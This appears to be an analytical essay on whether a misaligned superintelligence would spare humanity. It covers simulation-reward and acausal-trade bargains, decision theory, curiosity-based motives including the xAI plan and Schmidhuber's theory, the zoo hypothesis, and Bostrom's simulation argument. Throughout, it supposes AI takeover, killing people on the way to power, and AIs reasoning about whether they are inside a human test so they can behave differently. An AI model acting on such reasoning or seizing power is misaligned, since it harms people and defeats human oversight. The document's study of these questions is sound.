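| 1 planet | 1,000 planets | 1 in 1,001 |
| 17 billion planets | 10 planets | Near certainty |
| 17 billion planets | 170 billion planets | 1 in 11 |

The rows with 17 billion planets allow for delay. Waiting a month would put about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe out of range, which is 17 billion planets if there are 10²¹ in all. Ten planets would be far too small a reward for that. Matolcsi agrees and would offer more. He estimates that even a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of its resources, allowing for rival aliens. He thinks enough people would want to save their families that together they would offer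 one part in ten million.

Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the chance that we live in a simulation at about 20 percent. That is more than 1/11, but it includes simulations whose makers don't care what happens to humans. An AI that cares only about real planets neither gains nor loses by sparing people in those simulations. With an 80 percent chance that its world is real, it gives up 0.8 planets on average by sparing them. At least 8 of the 20 percentage points would have to belong to simulators who would give a reward of ten planets to make up for this loss.

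The AI's attitude to risk can matter far more than the size of the reward. In a simulation it owns nothing real, so a reward of ten planets may mean a great deal to it, while giving up one planet out of 10²¹ may mean almost nothing. If the value it places on its planets grows with the square root of their number, it would spare people when the chance of a rewarding simulation is above about five in a trillion. It would have to be practically certain of being in such a simulation if the value instead grows with the square of their number, because it would then care most about owning nearly everything.

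Some AIs may want only to survive or to finish a limited task. Matolcsi would ask these AIs to do more, by building a successor that shared human values and handing power to it, with a guarantee of their own safety. If they did, the simulators would let them live. An AI that only spared people would have a 50 percent chance of survival, and one that harmed them would have at most 25 percent. Matolcsi is much less sure of this version, because the AI might instead conquer the universe, simulate its own early existence many times and let every copy live. Greenblatt also thinks that anyone else with a computer could make such an AI a similar offer, so humans would have to offer more than any of them.

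Matolcsi's scale of rewards also affects whether an AI would leave people alive or upload them. He would still give two planets to an AI that killed everyone but ran them as uploads, provided the uploads were conscious. Suppose running the uploads takes a thousandth of a planet. An AI that thinks the chance of being in a simulation with these rewards is between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 9 would then do best to scan people and take Earth. Above 1 in 9, it should leave people where they are for the chance of eight more planets. Simulators who wanted living people to survive would do better to reward uploads less or not at all.

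Rewards like these would do little to stop an AI from killing people on its way to power. Matolcsi would deduct planets in proportion to the number of deaths, but the AI would lose far more from even a slightly lower chance of winning the universe than from that deduction.

### The same bargain without simulations

The number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that values every planet equally. Suppose humans win control of their future in a share w of the worlds like ours, and a misaligned AI wins in the rest. Each group of human winners runs n simulations and pays r in each. For every AI in a real world there are then wn/(1 − w) AIs in simulations, and sparing people is worthwhile if

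wnr > (1 − w)c.

Here nr is the total amount of resources that each group of winners spends, so a million simulations with ten planets each have the same effect as one simulation with ten million planets. If sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources and each group of winners spends a millionth of theirs, w has to be only about one in a thousand.

The winners would therefore not need simulations if they could predict a particular AI's behavior some other way. If they concluded that it would spare its humans, they would set aside planets in their own world, which the AI would never see, and fill them with whatever it wanted. The AI would spare its humans because it predicted that the winners would reward AIs that did so. This is acausal trade, cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do.

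The winners might live in a distant part of an infinite universe or in another branch of our own. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches, often called Everett branches, in which chance events turn out differently.

Acausal trade depends more on the AI's decision theory, its rule for choosing between actions, than Matolcsi's simulations do. An AI that follows causal decision theory chooses whatever action will cause the best results. It could still be interested in the ten planets, because if it is in a simulation, its good behavior would cause the simulators to hand them over. But it would refuse to trade with another branch, because nothing it does here can cause anyone there to make paperclips.

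Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news. Sparing people might be good news about what the winners are building. Under functional decision theory, developed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses as if its choice also determined every accurate prediction of it. In some related theories, the agent follows the policy it would have wanted before it learned which world it was in. Such an AI wouldn't need to rewrite its code early, because learning that its world was real wouldn't change its decision.

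A powerful agent may not follow any theory that supports acausal trade. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a decision theory can recommend the best policy by its own standards without helping the agents who follow it to acquire more resources, so we can't assume that competition will favor acausal traders. Matolcsi would run real simulations partly for this reason. They add little to the total resources required, and they might persuade a newly powerful AI that follows causal decision theory.

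In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a form of cooperation, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, that doesn't require predicting a particular partner. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents who reason much as you do but want different things. When you decide to do something for their goals, you learn that they are probably deciding to do something for yours. A paperclip maximizer might spare humans because that decision is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere, some of whom care about species like ours, are more likely to make paperclips.

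For this bargain to work, the AI has to treat its own choice as evidence about what others choose, and it has to care about paperclips it will never see. Its reasoning must also resemble that of agents with quite different goals. Humans would contribute nothing to the bargain, so they would benefit only if enough of the cooperating agents wanted humans alive, and wanted this more than the other things an AI could do for those agents with the same resources.

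### Whether enough humans win

Soares argued in 2022 that decision theory won't get humans good treatment from a misaligned AI. Several of the proposals he criticizes are weaker than Matolcsi's plan. In one, people ask an AI for half the universe and promise to use part of that half to simulate and reward it. If the reward is 1 percent of the universe, the AI ends up with 51 percent when it could have had everything. In another, people threaten that if the AI refuses, they will make copies of it and give them no reward. Soares thinks a sensible agent ignores such threats, because giving in would invite more of them. In Matolcsi's plan, the reward comes from worlds that humans won anyway, and he wants even uncooperative AIs to be better off than if nobody had created them.

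Soares made some more relevant objections in the discussions under both essays. He argued that the probability we assign to humans winning is not the same as the share of branches in which they win. You might give humanity a 20 percent chance because you don't know how hard alignment is. But if it is too hard for us, we lose in nearly every branch that starts from here. Suppose winning would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. Humans would then win in 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. Even if the winners gave away everything they had, it would be worth less to the AI than a single planet out of 10²¹.

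Matolcsi replied that the winners could descend from the humanity of 200 years ago, or from any civilization similar enough to think of the same plan, and not only from branches that split off today. He and Greenblatt also pointed out that tiny chance events affect which people are born. If one person's work lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, and a few quantum events decided whether that person was born, the share of winning branches must be vastly larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 such events could change a great deal over 50 years, but thought they could change much less over the last few years.

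People who split off from us a year before the disaster would probably care a lot about us, but hardly any of them survive. Going further back brings in distant relatives and aliens, who are more likely to have survived but have less reason to care about us in particular and many more doomed civilizations to help.

Greenblatt suggested that successful civilizations might help us as a form of insurance, because a civilization that doesn't yet know how competent it is would want to join a scheme in which those that succeed rescue those that fail. Soares answered that nobody shares cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumor. Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten. They disagree partly about whether an agent should keep a bargain that it never made but would have made when it knew less. Soares also worried that a whole group of similar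 civilizations might fail together, leaving none to rescue the others.

Greenblatt's rough numbers were more encouraging. If evolved species control 1 percent of all resources and use a millionth of that to rescue others, one part in 100 million of the total goes to rescue. That is ten times the highest published estimate of what sparing Earth would take, which is one billionth, but it has to be shared among all the species that need rescue.

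### Which AIs to pay

Soares also objected that the winners wouldn't know which AI to reward. An AI might want paperclips or gold obelisks, and there may be an enormous number of other possible goals. If it took 100 bits of information to specify an AI's goals, there would be about 10³⁰ kinds of AI, far too many for one civilization to simulate and reward.

Each group of winners can reward one kind of misaligned AI, picked at random with the same odds that kind had of arising, instead of rewarding every kind. If one misaligned AI in a thousand wants gold obelisks, then one reward in a thousand goes to such an AI. The share is the same on both sides of the bargain, so it cancels out.

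Soares doubted that the winners could get the odds right. They would be guessing at the result of billions of years of history and would probably spread their guesses over many AIs that never arise anywhere. Matolcsi thought this didn't matter as long as the AI couldn't tell which kind it was either. Soares conceded the point while the two were working out the terms of a bet on it, partly because the winners wouldn't need to guess. They could wait for a young civilization in their own region to build an AI and test that one. He still thought it would be hard to fool a superintelligence with an invented history, and that in practice the hope might again depend on nearby aliens.

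### Whether the winners would keep their word

The winners might prefer to spend their resources on something else. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, in which case rescuing people elsewhere is a bad use of planets. One commenter strongly disagreed because a tiny fraction of the universe would give them nearly everything they wanted. The commenter would rather have a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including their loved ones, than a 1 percent chance of any outcome, however good.

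Matolcsi doesn't need everyone to agree. If eight billion people divided the universe equally, 80 of them could supply one part in 100 million by giving up their shares. But he accepts that someone who only wants as many happy lives as possible should refuse, because the winners give up more planets than they save.

Wei Dai raised a more basic problem: people today can't bind their future selves, whose lives a superintelligence will have transformed. Matolcsi had promised to support the plan if he lived to see such a future, and Dai compared this to a child's vow to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that if the child had promised only a hundred-millionth of his fortune, the rich adult would probably keep his word. Dai thought this analogy failed too, because rich people give away small sums easily when extra money does little for them,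 but people who valued every additional planet equally would feel the loss of each one.

An AI would therefore have to guess whether the winners will hand over the planets. If it thinks they are as likely to do so as not, the ten planets are worth five to it, and the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6. Its guess would depend on what kind of people win, and Matolcsi wrote partly to give it evidence that some humans want to reward it. He also saw a reason to make a promise while people were still frightened, because after a million years of safety they might no longer care enough about those who hadn't survived. Another commenter advised against any firm commitment, since acausal trade could expose people to blackmail that nobody yet understands. Matolcsi largely agreed and promised only to remember how frightened he had been.

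### Simulators with opposite wishes

Other simulators might want something quite different. Soares saw no reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans rather than for filling its world with molecular corkscrews. This objection resembles an old reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case God exists. The reply is that there might just as well be a god who punishes believers.

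Most other simulators' wishes don't conflict with sparing Earth, however. If some simulators wanted corkscrews, an AI could try to please both kinds by leaving Earth alone and making corkscrews from the rest of the universe. Simulators who only want to study possible rivals have no reason to reward either outcome. Their simulations make the AI less likely to be in the real world and less likely to be in a rewarding simulation, both in the same proportion, so they don't change what an AI that cares only about real planets should do.

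Simulators who would reward the AI for harming people weaken its incentive to spare them. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the world is real, a 20 percent chance that simulators will give the AI ten planets for sparing humans, and a 10 percent chance that others will give it ten for killing them. On average, sparing humans gains the AI two planets from the first group and forgoes one from the second. The net gain of one planet is still more than the expected loss of 0.7 planets from not taking Earth in the real world. If both groups were equally likely, their offers would cancel out, and an AI indifferent to humans would take Earth for its resources.

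It is hard to see who would reward a simulated AI for killing humans. One commenter pointed out that an AI that had won its own world could also simulate young AIs and leave them free to pursue their goals, so that its younger self would be confident it was not in one of the humans' tests. The victorious AI would have far more resources than the human winners and could run many more simulations. But simulations without rewards don't affect the choice of an AI that cares only about real planets. To change that choice, the victorious AI would have to reward young AIs for killing humans, and offer more than the humans do. Each success would gain only one more planet for AIs like itself, and it would not give up ten planets for one. Humans might, because they care much more about a living Earth than about ten empty planets.

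If crows had evolved into a great civilization in another branch, they too might simulate us, to see how we treat crows. Matolcsi doubts that they would, because no crow ever feared losing a war with primates and wished for such a bargain, whereas the human descendants he has in mind would include people who remembered being afraid of an AI.

An AI might still find so many possible simulators that it gave up trying to please any of them. Both *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* and Matolcsi's own list include this danger. Matolcsi thinks Earth's own descendants are the most obvious candidates to simulate this point in its history. But misaligned AIs that took over in other branches would also be interested in this period, and they would have no reason to reward keeping humans alive unless they had some stake in it.

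## Curiosity as a motive

Some AI researchers and entrepreneurs hope that a superintelligence would keep people because it found them interesting. An AI that keeps people for their labour, for its reputation or for a simulator's reward is instead using them as a means to something else.

### Wanting to know

A child who loves dinosaurs may learn the names of fifty species without expecting to use them. *Maximal curiousity is not useful* gives such a child as an example of someone who cares about truth for its own sake.

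A curious AI would likewise want to know about people even if no decision depended on the answer. But it would value the knowledge for its own sake, and people only as one source of it, so it may not keep them once it has learned what it wants to know.

Soares argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that an AI with difficult goals needs to investigate surprises, but can do so because the answers might be useful, without caring about discovery for its own sake as humans do. People who expect a superintelligence to be curious often argue that nothing can learn without curiosity. Soares replies that this conflates the behavior with the human motive.

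In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI without curiosity could still make discoveries whose use nobody could foresee. They imagine a curious person who digs in an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds treasure. An AI without curiosity could notice that looking into oddities has often been useful in unexpected ways, make it a policy to dig whenever digging takes little effort, and find the treasure too. They compare giving this AI a love of discovery to giving a driver a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. The driver already opens the door when necessary, and might now open and close it repeatedly for enjoyment.

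An AI that investigates only as a means to another goal stops when it has learned enough. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies. It might use up one galaxy, a billionth of its resources, trying every plausible recipe, then stop researching and make the best one until the end of time.

Whether real AIs will be curious in the stronger sense is an open question. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that training might turn some useful strategies into things an AI wants for their own sake, as evolution did with humans. A commenter on Soares's post expects this by default, because an AI that is rewarded for exploring can improve itself through free play long before it can plan its own research. Another commenter points out that AIs can share what they learn directly, which animals can't. A fleet of robots could test a thousand theories by having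 each robot stick to one, without any of them needing to be curious.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. This is plausible if the AI values discovery only for its uses. But an AI that values discovery for its own sake should refuse the replacement, because it has the usual reason to protect its final goals from change.

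### People as an interesting subject

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on curious machines since 1990. The headline of a 2017 interview in The Hindu gives his forecast that AIs won't really rule us but "will be very interested in us". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicted that AIs would at first be fascinated by life and by the civilization that produced them, but would lose interest once they understood these things, as anybody does, and would then learn most from other AIs. He also doesn't expect every AI to be curious. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he wrote that once someone publishes a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give their AIs many different goals, often in conflict with human ones.

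Elon Musk made curiosity the basis of xAI's safety plan. When the company launched in July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he aimed to build an AI whose overarching purpose was to understand the universe. He argued that a maximally curious AI would favor humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

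Musk often compares people living alongside a superintelligence to chimpanzees. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised the comparison as an objection. He said that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't trying to spread chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have given them protected zones instead. Patel later summed up the plan as hoping that AI "just keeps us around because we're interesting", and Musk replied that it was only realistic. He doubted that anyone could control something a million times more intelligent than all living things combined.

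Musk repeated the argument to the biographer Walter Isaacson on *The Builders*, a podcast released in October 2026. He said an AI curious about life and the universe would probably rather see humans keep developing and settle other planets, and it might have as little interest in ruling us as we have in ruling the chimpanzees in a forest.

In December, on Tablet magazine's podcast *God Coded*, Musk imagined a superintelligence watching nations form alliances and go to war, and taking notes, as we do when we watch chimpanzee tribes fight and make up. He also suggested that aliens may have ignored us because we are too primitive, just as people on a passing boat might look once at an island of chimpanzees and sail on. Musk's plan needs an AI with the lasting interest of a primatologist, who may watch the same animals for decades, but a general interest in the universe might produce an AI that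 looks once and moves on. According to IBTimes UK, the reason Musk gave in December for keeping humans was that they are resilient and could be a safeguard if digital minds proved fragile, which has little to do with curiosity.

### How long the interest would last

Schmidhuber also has a mathematical theory of curiosity, which describes more exactly when an AI would get bored. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is a short rule that replaces long lists of the positions of falling apples. Each time the agent finds a better model, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits the model saves.

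Suppose an AI records 1,000 yes-or-no decisions by the people of a village. Without a model, it needs 1,000 bits, one for each decision. Once it notices the villagers' main habits, it can describe the same decisions in 600 bits by recording those habits and the exceptions to them. Working out who influences whom reduces the total to 500 bits, and a long study of how the weather affects people's moods reduces it to 490. If the AI's reward is the number of bits each discovery saves, its rewards are 400, 100 and 10. They shrink because the AI has less left to learn about the villagers, even though the villagers are no simpler than before.

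The rewards add up to 510, which is the length of the first description minus the length of the last. The same is true of any fixed record. If L₀ is the length of its first description and K is the length of the shortest possible one, the agent can never get more than L₀ − K from it. If the remaining 490 bits are random, the AI has already received all the reward this record can give.

New behavior, such as another 1,000 decisions by the village, renews the AI's interest only if it follows a pattern that the AI doesn't yet know but can learn.

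| What the villagers do next | Bits needed with the old model | Bits needed after further study | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 490 | 490 | 0 |
| Adopt a new religion with its own rules | 900 | 550 | 350 |
| Decide everything by tossing coins | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

In the first case the AI receives plenty of new information, but all of it is the kind it expected. In the last case it can predict nothing, and more study won't help. Schmidhuber illustrates this with one agent sitting in a dark room and another watching white noise on a screen. Both get bored because neither can improve its model.

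The agent also gets bored with something it could still learn about if the same effort would teach it more elsewhere. If another month of computing would save 10 bits on the villagers and 50 on the local beetles, it studies the beetles.

A superintelligence would probably get through the existing material quickly. Schmidhuber estimates that a brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. For eight billion people, that is 8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second. If the AI used a million operations on each bit, it could keep up with everything that everyone sees and hears with 800,000 of today's best chips, which would draw about 800 megawatts. From then on, it would learn about people only as fast as they did something new to it. A new religion or scientific revolution might be worth waiting for, but few occur per century, and an AI that had studied thousands of simulated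 societies might find that most fit a pattern it already knew.

The AI would also have to guess whether another surprise was coming. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) treats how interesting something is now as a rule of thumb for predicting how much an agent will learn from it later. An AI that relied on this rule might see its rewards fall from 400 to 100 to 10 and give up on the village just before the new religion arrived. Option value would be a reason to keep the villagers a little longer, or at least keep scans of them.

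### More interesting uses for the same matter

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel granted that people are more interesting than rocks but doubted that they are more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a minuscule number of extra robots, all alike, and would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

Schmidhuber's theory gives this reply some support. If an AI tires of people, it should also tire of robots and stars. After it has filled a billion solar systems with its projects, filling another may teach it almost nothing. People would then only need to be more interesting than the AI's dullest use of a similar amount of matter, which is much easier than being the most interesting thing in the universe.

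A curious AI could replace humans on Earth with something new. Scott Alexander made this objection in a reply to Musk, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Alexander didn't know whether humans are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people, but thought that after a thousand years of studying humans, an AI would surely begin to prefer the lizard-people. It could have both by putting the lizard-people on another planet, so this alone doesn't doom humanity. But for humans to keep Earth, the AI would have to prefer them to every new use it thought of for the planet.

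An AI that wanted only compression progress would have a much better use for Earth than preserving weaker agents. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose devices that generate complicated output from a simple hidden number, called a seed, and then reveal the seed. Suppose a device turns a 100-bit seed into a million bits that look random. Before the AI sees the seed, it needs about a million bits to describe the output. Afterward it needs only the seed and a short program, which saves nearly a million bits. Yudkowsky raised this objection with Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009.

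Yudkowsky and Soares say the AI could get these rewards thousands or millions of times faster than it could by keeping people and talking to them. Their figure looks reasonable. If producing and checking each bit took 100 operations, 80 of today's chips could generate as many bits as eight billion people take in through their senses. The chips would use 80 kilowatts, one ten-millionth of the power that those people's bodies need. This comparison overstates what people would contribute, because most of what they see and hear would teach the AI nothing.

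An AI with this kind of curiosity would also never run out of uses for matter. Each new device with a new seed would save as many bits as the last, so the AI would gain as much from converting the billionth solar system as the first. People would no longer be competing for matter with something the AI finds dull.

Most of us would say that an AI watching these devices isn't learning anything. Someone could try to fix the theory by not rewarding the agent for solving puzzles it set itself. But Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity can be satisfied better by something very boring to us than by people. Alexander's example is an AI that values complexity and replaces humans with random noise. Schmidhuber's definition excludes noise but not the hidden seeds.

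Developers may not be able to choose which definition of curiosity an AI adopts. They train it by rewarding behavior that looks curious, and many different goals could produce that behavior. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test by discovering lost Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons, but its goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because it would know every fact about an empty one. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would make the world harder to know.

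An AI that wants to make as many discoveries as possible has some reason to preserve a changing civilization, but one that wants as few unanswered questions as possible has a reason to end it. The two might behave alike for years, while there is still plenty to discover.

### Studying people to death

Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well as a result. Even an AI that found people the most interesting thing in the universe might treat them badly. If it found suffering as interesting as happiness, it could let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It could also keep people in tanks and prod them. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of extremely contented rats to see what would happen, but after they found out, they went back to measuring how long rats struggle before drowning.

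The AI might also be curious about only a small part of us. Alexander supposes that fingerprints turn out to be the least predictable thing about humans, while our food culture follows from a few simple facts about taste. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

Alexander expects that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run mostly crude simulations. After learning what it could about intelligent life in general, it would take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. Scans would satisfy much of its curiosity about us, because a good enough record of what people have already done holds every pattern that the living people could reveal. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn in their supplement on fascination that an AI interested in history might keep our brains in amber.

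Records of people can't show what they will do next, but simulations could replace living people in most research. An AI would need particular people alive only if it wanted to know what they will actually do. This curiosity is narrow, more like wanting to know how a story ends than wanting to find general laws, and an AI built to understand the universe might not have it.

### Watching from a distance

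Curiosity protects its subjects in one scenario from astronomy. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent aliens might be almost everywhere, but we never hear from them because they have set us aside in something like a wilderness area or a zoo.

Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, compared this with other explanations of the silence. There may be no other civilizations. Aliens may know about us and not care, since we are no threat and have nothing they want. Ball considered this indifference a likely explanation but an unpopular one, because people like to feel important. A few alien scientists, or a great many, may be studying us discreetly. Aliens might also meddle with us occasionally, or we might be an experiment in their laboratory.

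Ball cites a reason T. B. H. Kuiper and M. Morris gave in 1977 for discreet observers to stay hidden. If a superior civilization shared all its knowledge with us, our development would stop, because we would have little left to discover. Under Schmidhuber's theory, a curious observer might mind this. Human physicists who had learned their physics from aliens would produce nothing the aliens couldn't already predict, so the aliens would save no bits by watching them.

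A curious observer has reason to leave its subjects alone when it wants to know how they develop by themselves and has time to wait. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, asks whether a very advanced civilization could study a planet's culture through its entire technological development. Such a study would take thousands of years, and one careless message could ruin it. An observer who wants to know what causes what has more reason to interfere. To learn whether famine leads to war, it can wait for famines or cause them, and causing them is quicker and gives clearer results. The agent in Schmidhuber's theory chooses the experiments from which it expects to learn most.

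A superintelligence built on Earth would be badly placed to run a zoo of this kind, because its subjects would remember the takeover and have to live under guard. The takeover would already have ended the natural course of human history, so the superintelligence would have less to lose by experimenting.

We can't infer from the silence of the sky whether advanced observers usually restrain themselves. Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, whose paper Centauri Dreams (2024) discusses, ask whether the explanation must be "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", but we would hear nothing whether observers were hiding from us or didn't exist. Ball argues that if someone could destroy us and hasn't, we must be worth more to them alive, or at least not be much of a nuisance. In the latter case, we are safe only until they want the planet for something.

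Weaker agents might still be in danger if a powerful agent preserved them out of curiosity. Observers who didn't want to influence their subjects would have to let an epidemic or a nuclear war run its course, unless they cared more about preserving the subjects than about avoiding interference.

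## Amusement, companionship and recreating the past

A powerful agent might enjoy people's lives or company enough to keep watching them after it had stopped learning from them, just as readers return to novels whose endings they know. If it had human ancestors, it might also miss the past, want to honor those ancestors or want the dead back. Most writing on these motives concerns simulation, because the people the agent would enjoy are usually dead or imaginary. Much of it responds to an argument by Bostrom.

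### The simulation argument

Bostrom calls a civilization posthuman once it has acquired most of the technology that known physical laws allow. In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, he argues that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level ever become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

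He reaches this conclusion by counting people. Let fₚ be the fraction of human-level civilizations that become posthuman, fᵢ the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. For every original history there are then fₚfᵢN simulated ones on average. If a simulated history contains about as many people as an original one, the share of people who live in simulations is

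fₚfᵢN / (fₚfᵢN + 1).

Suppose a tenth of civilizations become posthuman, one posthuman civilization in a hundred is interested in simulating its ancestors, and each of those runs a million simulations. Then fₚfᵢN is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. There are a thousand simulated people for every original one, so simulated people make up 1,000/1,001 of the total, or about 99.9 percent.

The formula counts only conscious people, so the share is zero if simulated people have no experiences. Bostrom assumes that a program would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail. He also assumes that people with no evidence about whether they are simulated should treat the simulated share as their own chance of living in a simulation. Similarly, if 30 percent of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect, you should put your own chance of carrying it at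 30 percent until you are tested. Bostrom would divide his belief roughly equally among the three statements, so he doesn't conclude that we live in a simulation.

The formula also shows how rare an interest in simulating ancestors can be while still producing a great many simulated people. The table holds fₚ constant at one tenth.

| Posthuman civilizations that are interested | Simulations each of them runs | Simulated people per original person | Simulated share |
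|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 trillion | 10,000 | 99.99% |

By Bostrom's higher estimate of the computation each simulation requires, a computer with the mass of a large planet could run a million in one second and a trillion in 12 days.

A civilization counts as interested in ancestor simulations even if only a few of its members want them, provided those members have the resources to run them. If one in a billion members of a trillion-member posthuman civilization each ran a thousand ancestor simulations, the civilization would run a million in total. Bostrom therefore thinks ancestor simulations would be rare only if almost all advanced civilizations developed in the same direction, so that virtually none contained a rich individual who wanted to run such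 simulations and was free to do so.

But a large population produces a few enthusiasts only if its members' tastes vary. If one AI has taken over and every other mind is its copy or servant, even a trillion minds may share the same tastes. A takeover by a misaligned AI could therefore leave a civilization with no interest in ancestor simulations, even though its human founders would have loved them.

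A few enthusiasts would also help simulated people more than living ones. Anyone with a large enough computer can run a simulation without others' agreement, but there is only one Earth, and its inhabitants depend on whoever controls it. A thousand enthusiasts among a trillion agents could protect those inhabitants only if one of the thousand owned the planet or could buy it.

### Reasons for recreating people

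Hanson (2001) wrote *How To Live In A Simulation* after reading a draft of Bostrom's paper. He guesses at simulators' motives from the simulations people make now. Some of our descendants would want to learn what really happened in the past, or how history might have gone differently. But he thinks perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations would be for storytelling and entertainment. One of his examples is a person who wants to play a famous film actor at a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation might last a single night and include only the guests and a few people visible from the building. If the player left to wander the city, the computer might erase the guests and simulate the people in the street instead.

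Cannon (2013), in *Are We Living in a Family History Simulation?*, imagines version 42 of a genealogy program that friends use to watch their ancestors. The program runs at least a million simulations, containing about eight quadrillion people, for education, entertainment and research. Cannon supposes that about $150 would buy more computing power than all human brains combined, which would make simulating your ancestors an ordinary hobby.

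In *Historical Simulations* (2006), the legal scholar Peter Jenkins also expects a future society to want large numbers of completely realistic simulations of the past, and estimates that the technology will be widely available by about 2050. In a 2006 mailing-list message with the subject line *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?*, he lists their uses as "reflective nostalgia", historical research, testing new forms of AI and backing up civilization in dangerous times. Of these, backing up civilization is closest to preservation, because people who feared a catastrophe would want the copy to contain as much of the real population as possible. A nostalgic agent would not need such a complete copy and might prefer to leave out the unpleasant parts of the past.

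Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, imagines AIs that have turned the inhabited universe into one vast computer and whose affairs are as far above human concerns as ours are above those of bacteria. These AIs might still occasionally recall a human event from the distant past, just as people occasionally think about bacteria, even a particular one under a microscope. If an AI recalled the event in enough detail, the remembered person would be as alive in its thoughts as anywhere else. Moravec thinks such minds could replay all of human history many times with an infinitesimal fraction of their energy.

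Storage wouldn't be an obstacle either. Moravec allows 10¹⁸ bits for a person and their immediate surroundings, and about a hundred atoms per bit. At that density, the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would fit into a few hundred tons of matter.

A superintelligence that wanted company might find people tiring. Moravec compares a human mind among AIs in cyberspace to someone in a diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. If the AI thought a million times faster than its human companion, a one-second pause would seem to last more than 11 days. The AI could upload the companion to speed them up, or design a quicker one. Our descendants might think more slowly than a superintelligence and be easier to please. Hanson mentions the holodeck in *Star Trek*, a room where the crew acts out stories with computer-generated characters, and expects that some such characters will eventually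 be as sophisticated as real people.

### Bringing back the dead

Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, names the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov as one of the first to discuss resurrection by technology, which Fedorov considered a duty people owe to their fathers. Much later, the physicist Frank Tipler proposed that a superintelligence could reconstruct all possible people at the end of the universe, using the energy of its collapse. Most cosmologists now expect the universe to keep expanding, so that energy may never be available. An AI that planned to create every possible person would also have little reason to keep records of the actual ones.

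Turchin's plan depends on records. A future AI would collect every surviving trace of the past, including brain scans, DNA, letters and videos, then simulate the whole of human history and steer the simulation to match the evidence. The simulated Homer, for instance, would have to write the *Iliad*. Whenever someone died in the simulation, the AI would save the state of their mind and later wake them in an afterlife designed to resemble the one they had expected. Turchin would simulate everybody together because one fact can reveal something about many minds. For example, if a town had a tower, everyone who lived there knew about it.

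Many other facts have left no trace. Turchin imagines that Bob wants to bring back his friend John S. but can't remember whether the surname was Smith or Simpson. A quantum coin toss decides, and Bob gets John Simpson. The new man fits all of Bob's memories, but Bob's real friend was John Smith. Turchin suggests that if there are many universes, another Bob will have lost a John Simpson and received a John Smith, so the two Bobs between them bring back both men. Even if he is right, a resurrection can satisfy a mourner without returning the person who died in the mourner's own world.

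An agent that expects to want people back should scan them while they are alive, when none of the information is missing. It has less reason to keep them alive after the scan, unless it would miss them in the meantime.

### Whether posthumans would lose interest

In a December 2001 mailing list reply about Bostrom's argument, Samantha Atkins called an ancestor simulation an "overly complex snow-globe" on a posthuman's desk, pointless and even cruel to the people inside. She thought posthumans were much more likely to bring some of the dead into the future and let them design new lives. Bostrom mentions that posthumans might learn almost nothing from simulating their ancestors, and that they might regard recreational activities as a very inefficient way to get pleasure if they could stimulate their brains' reward centers directly.

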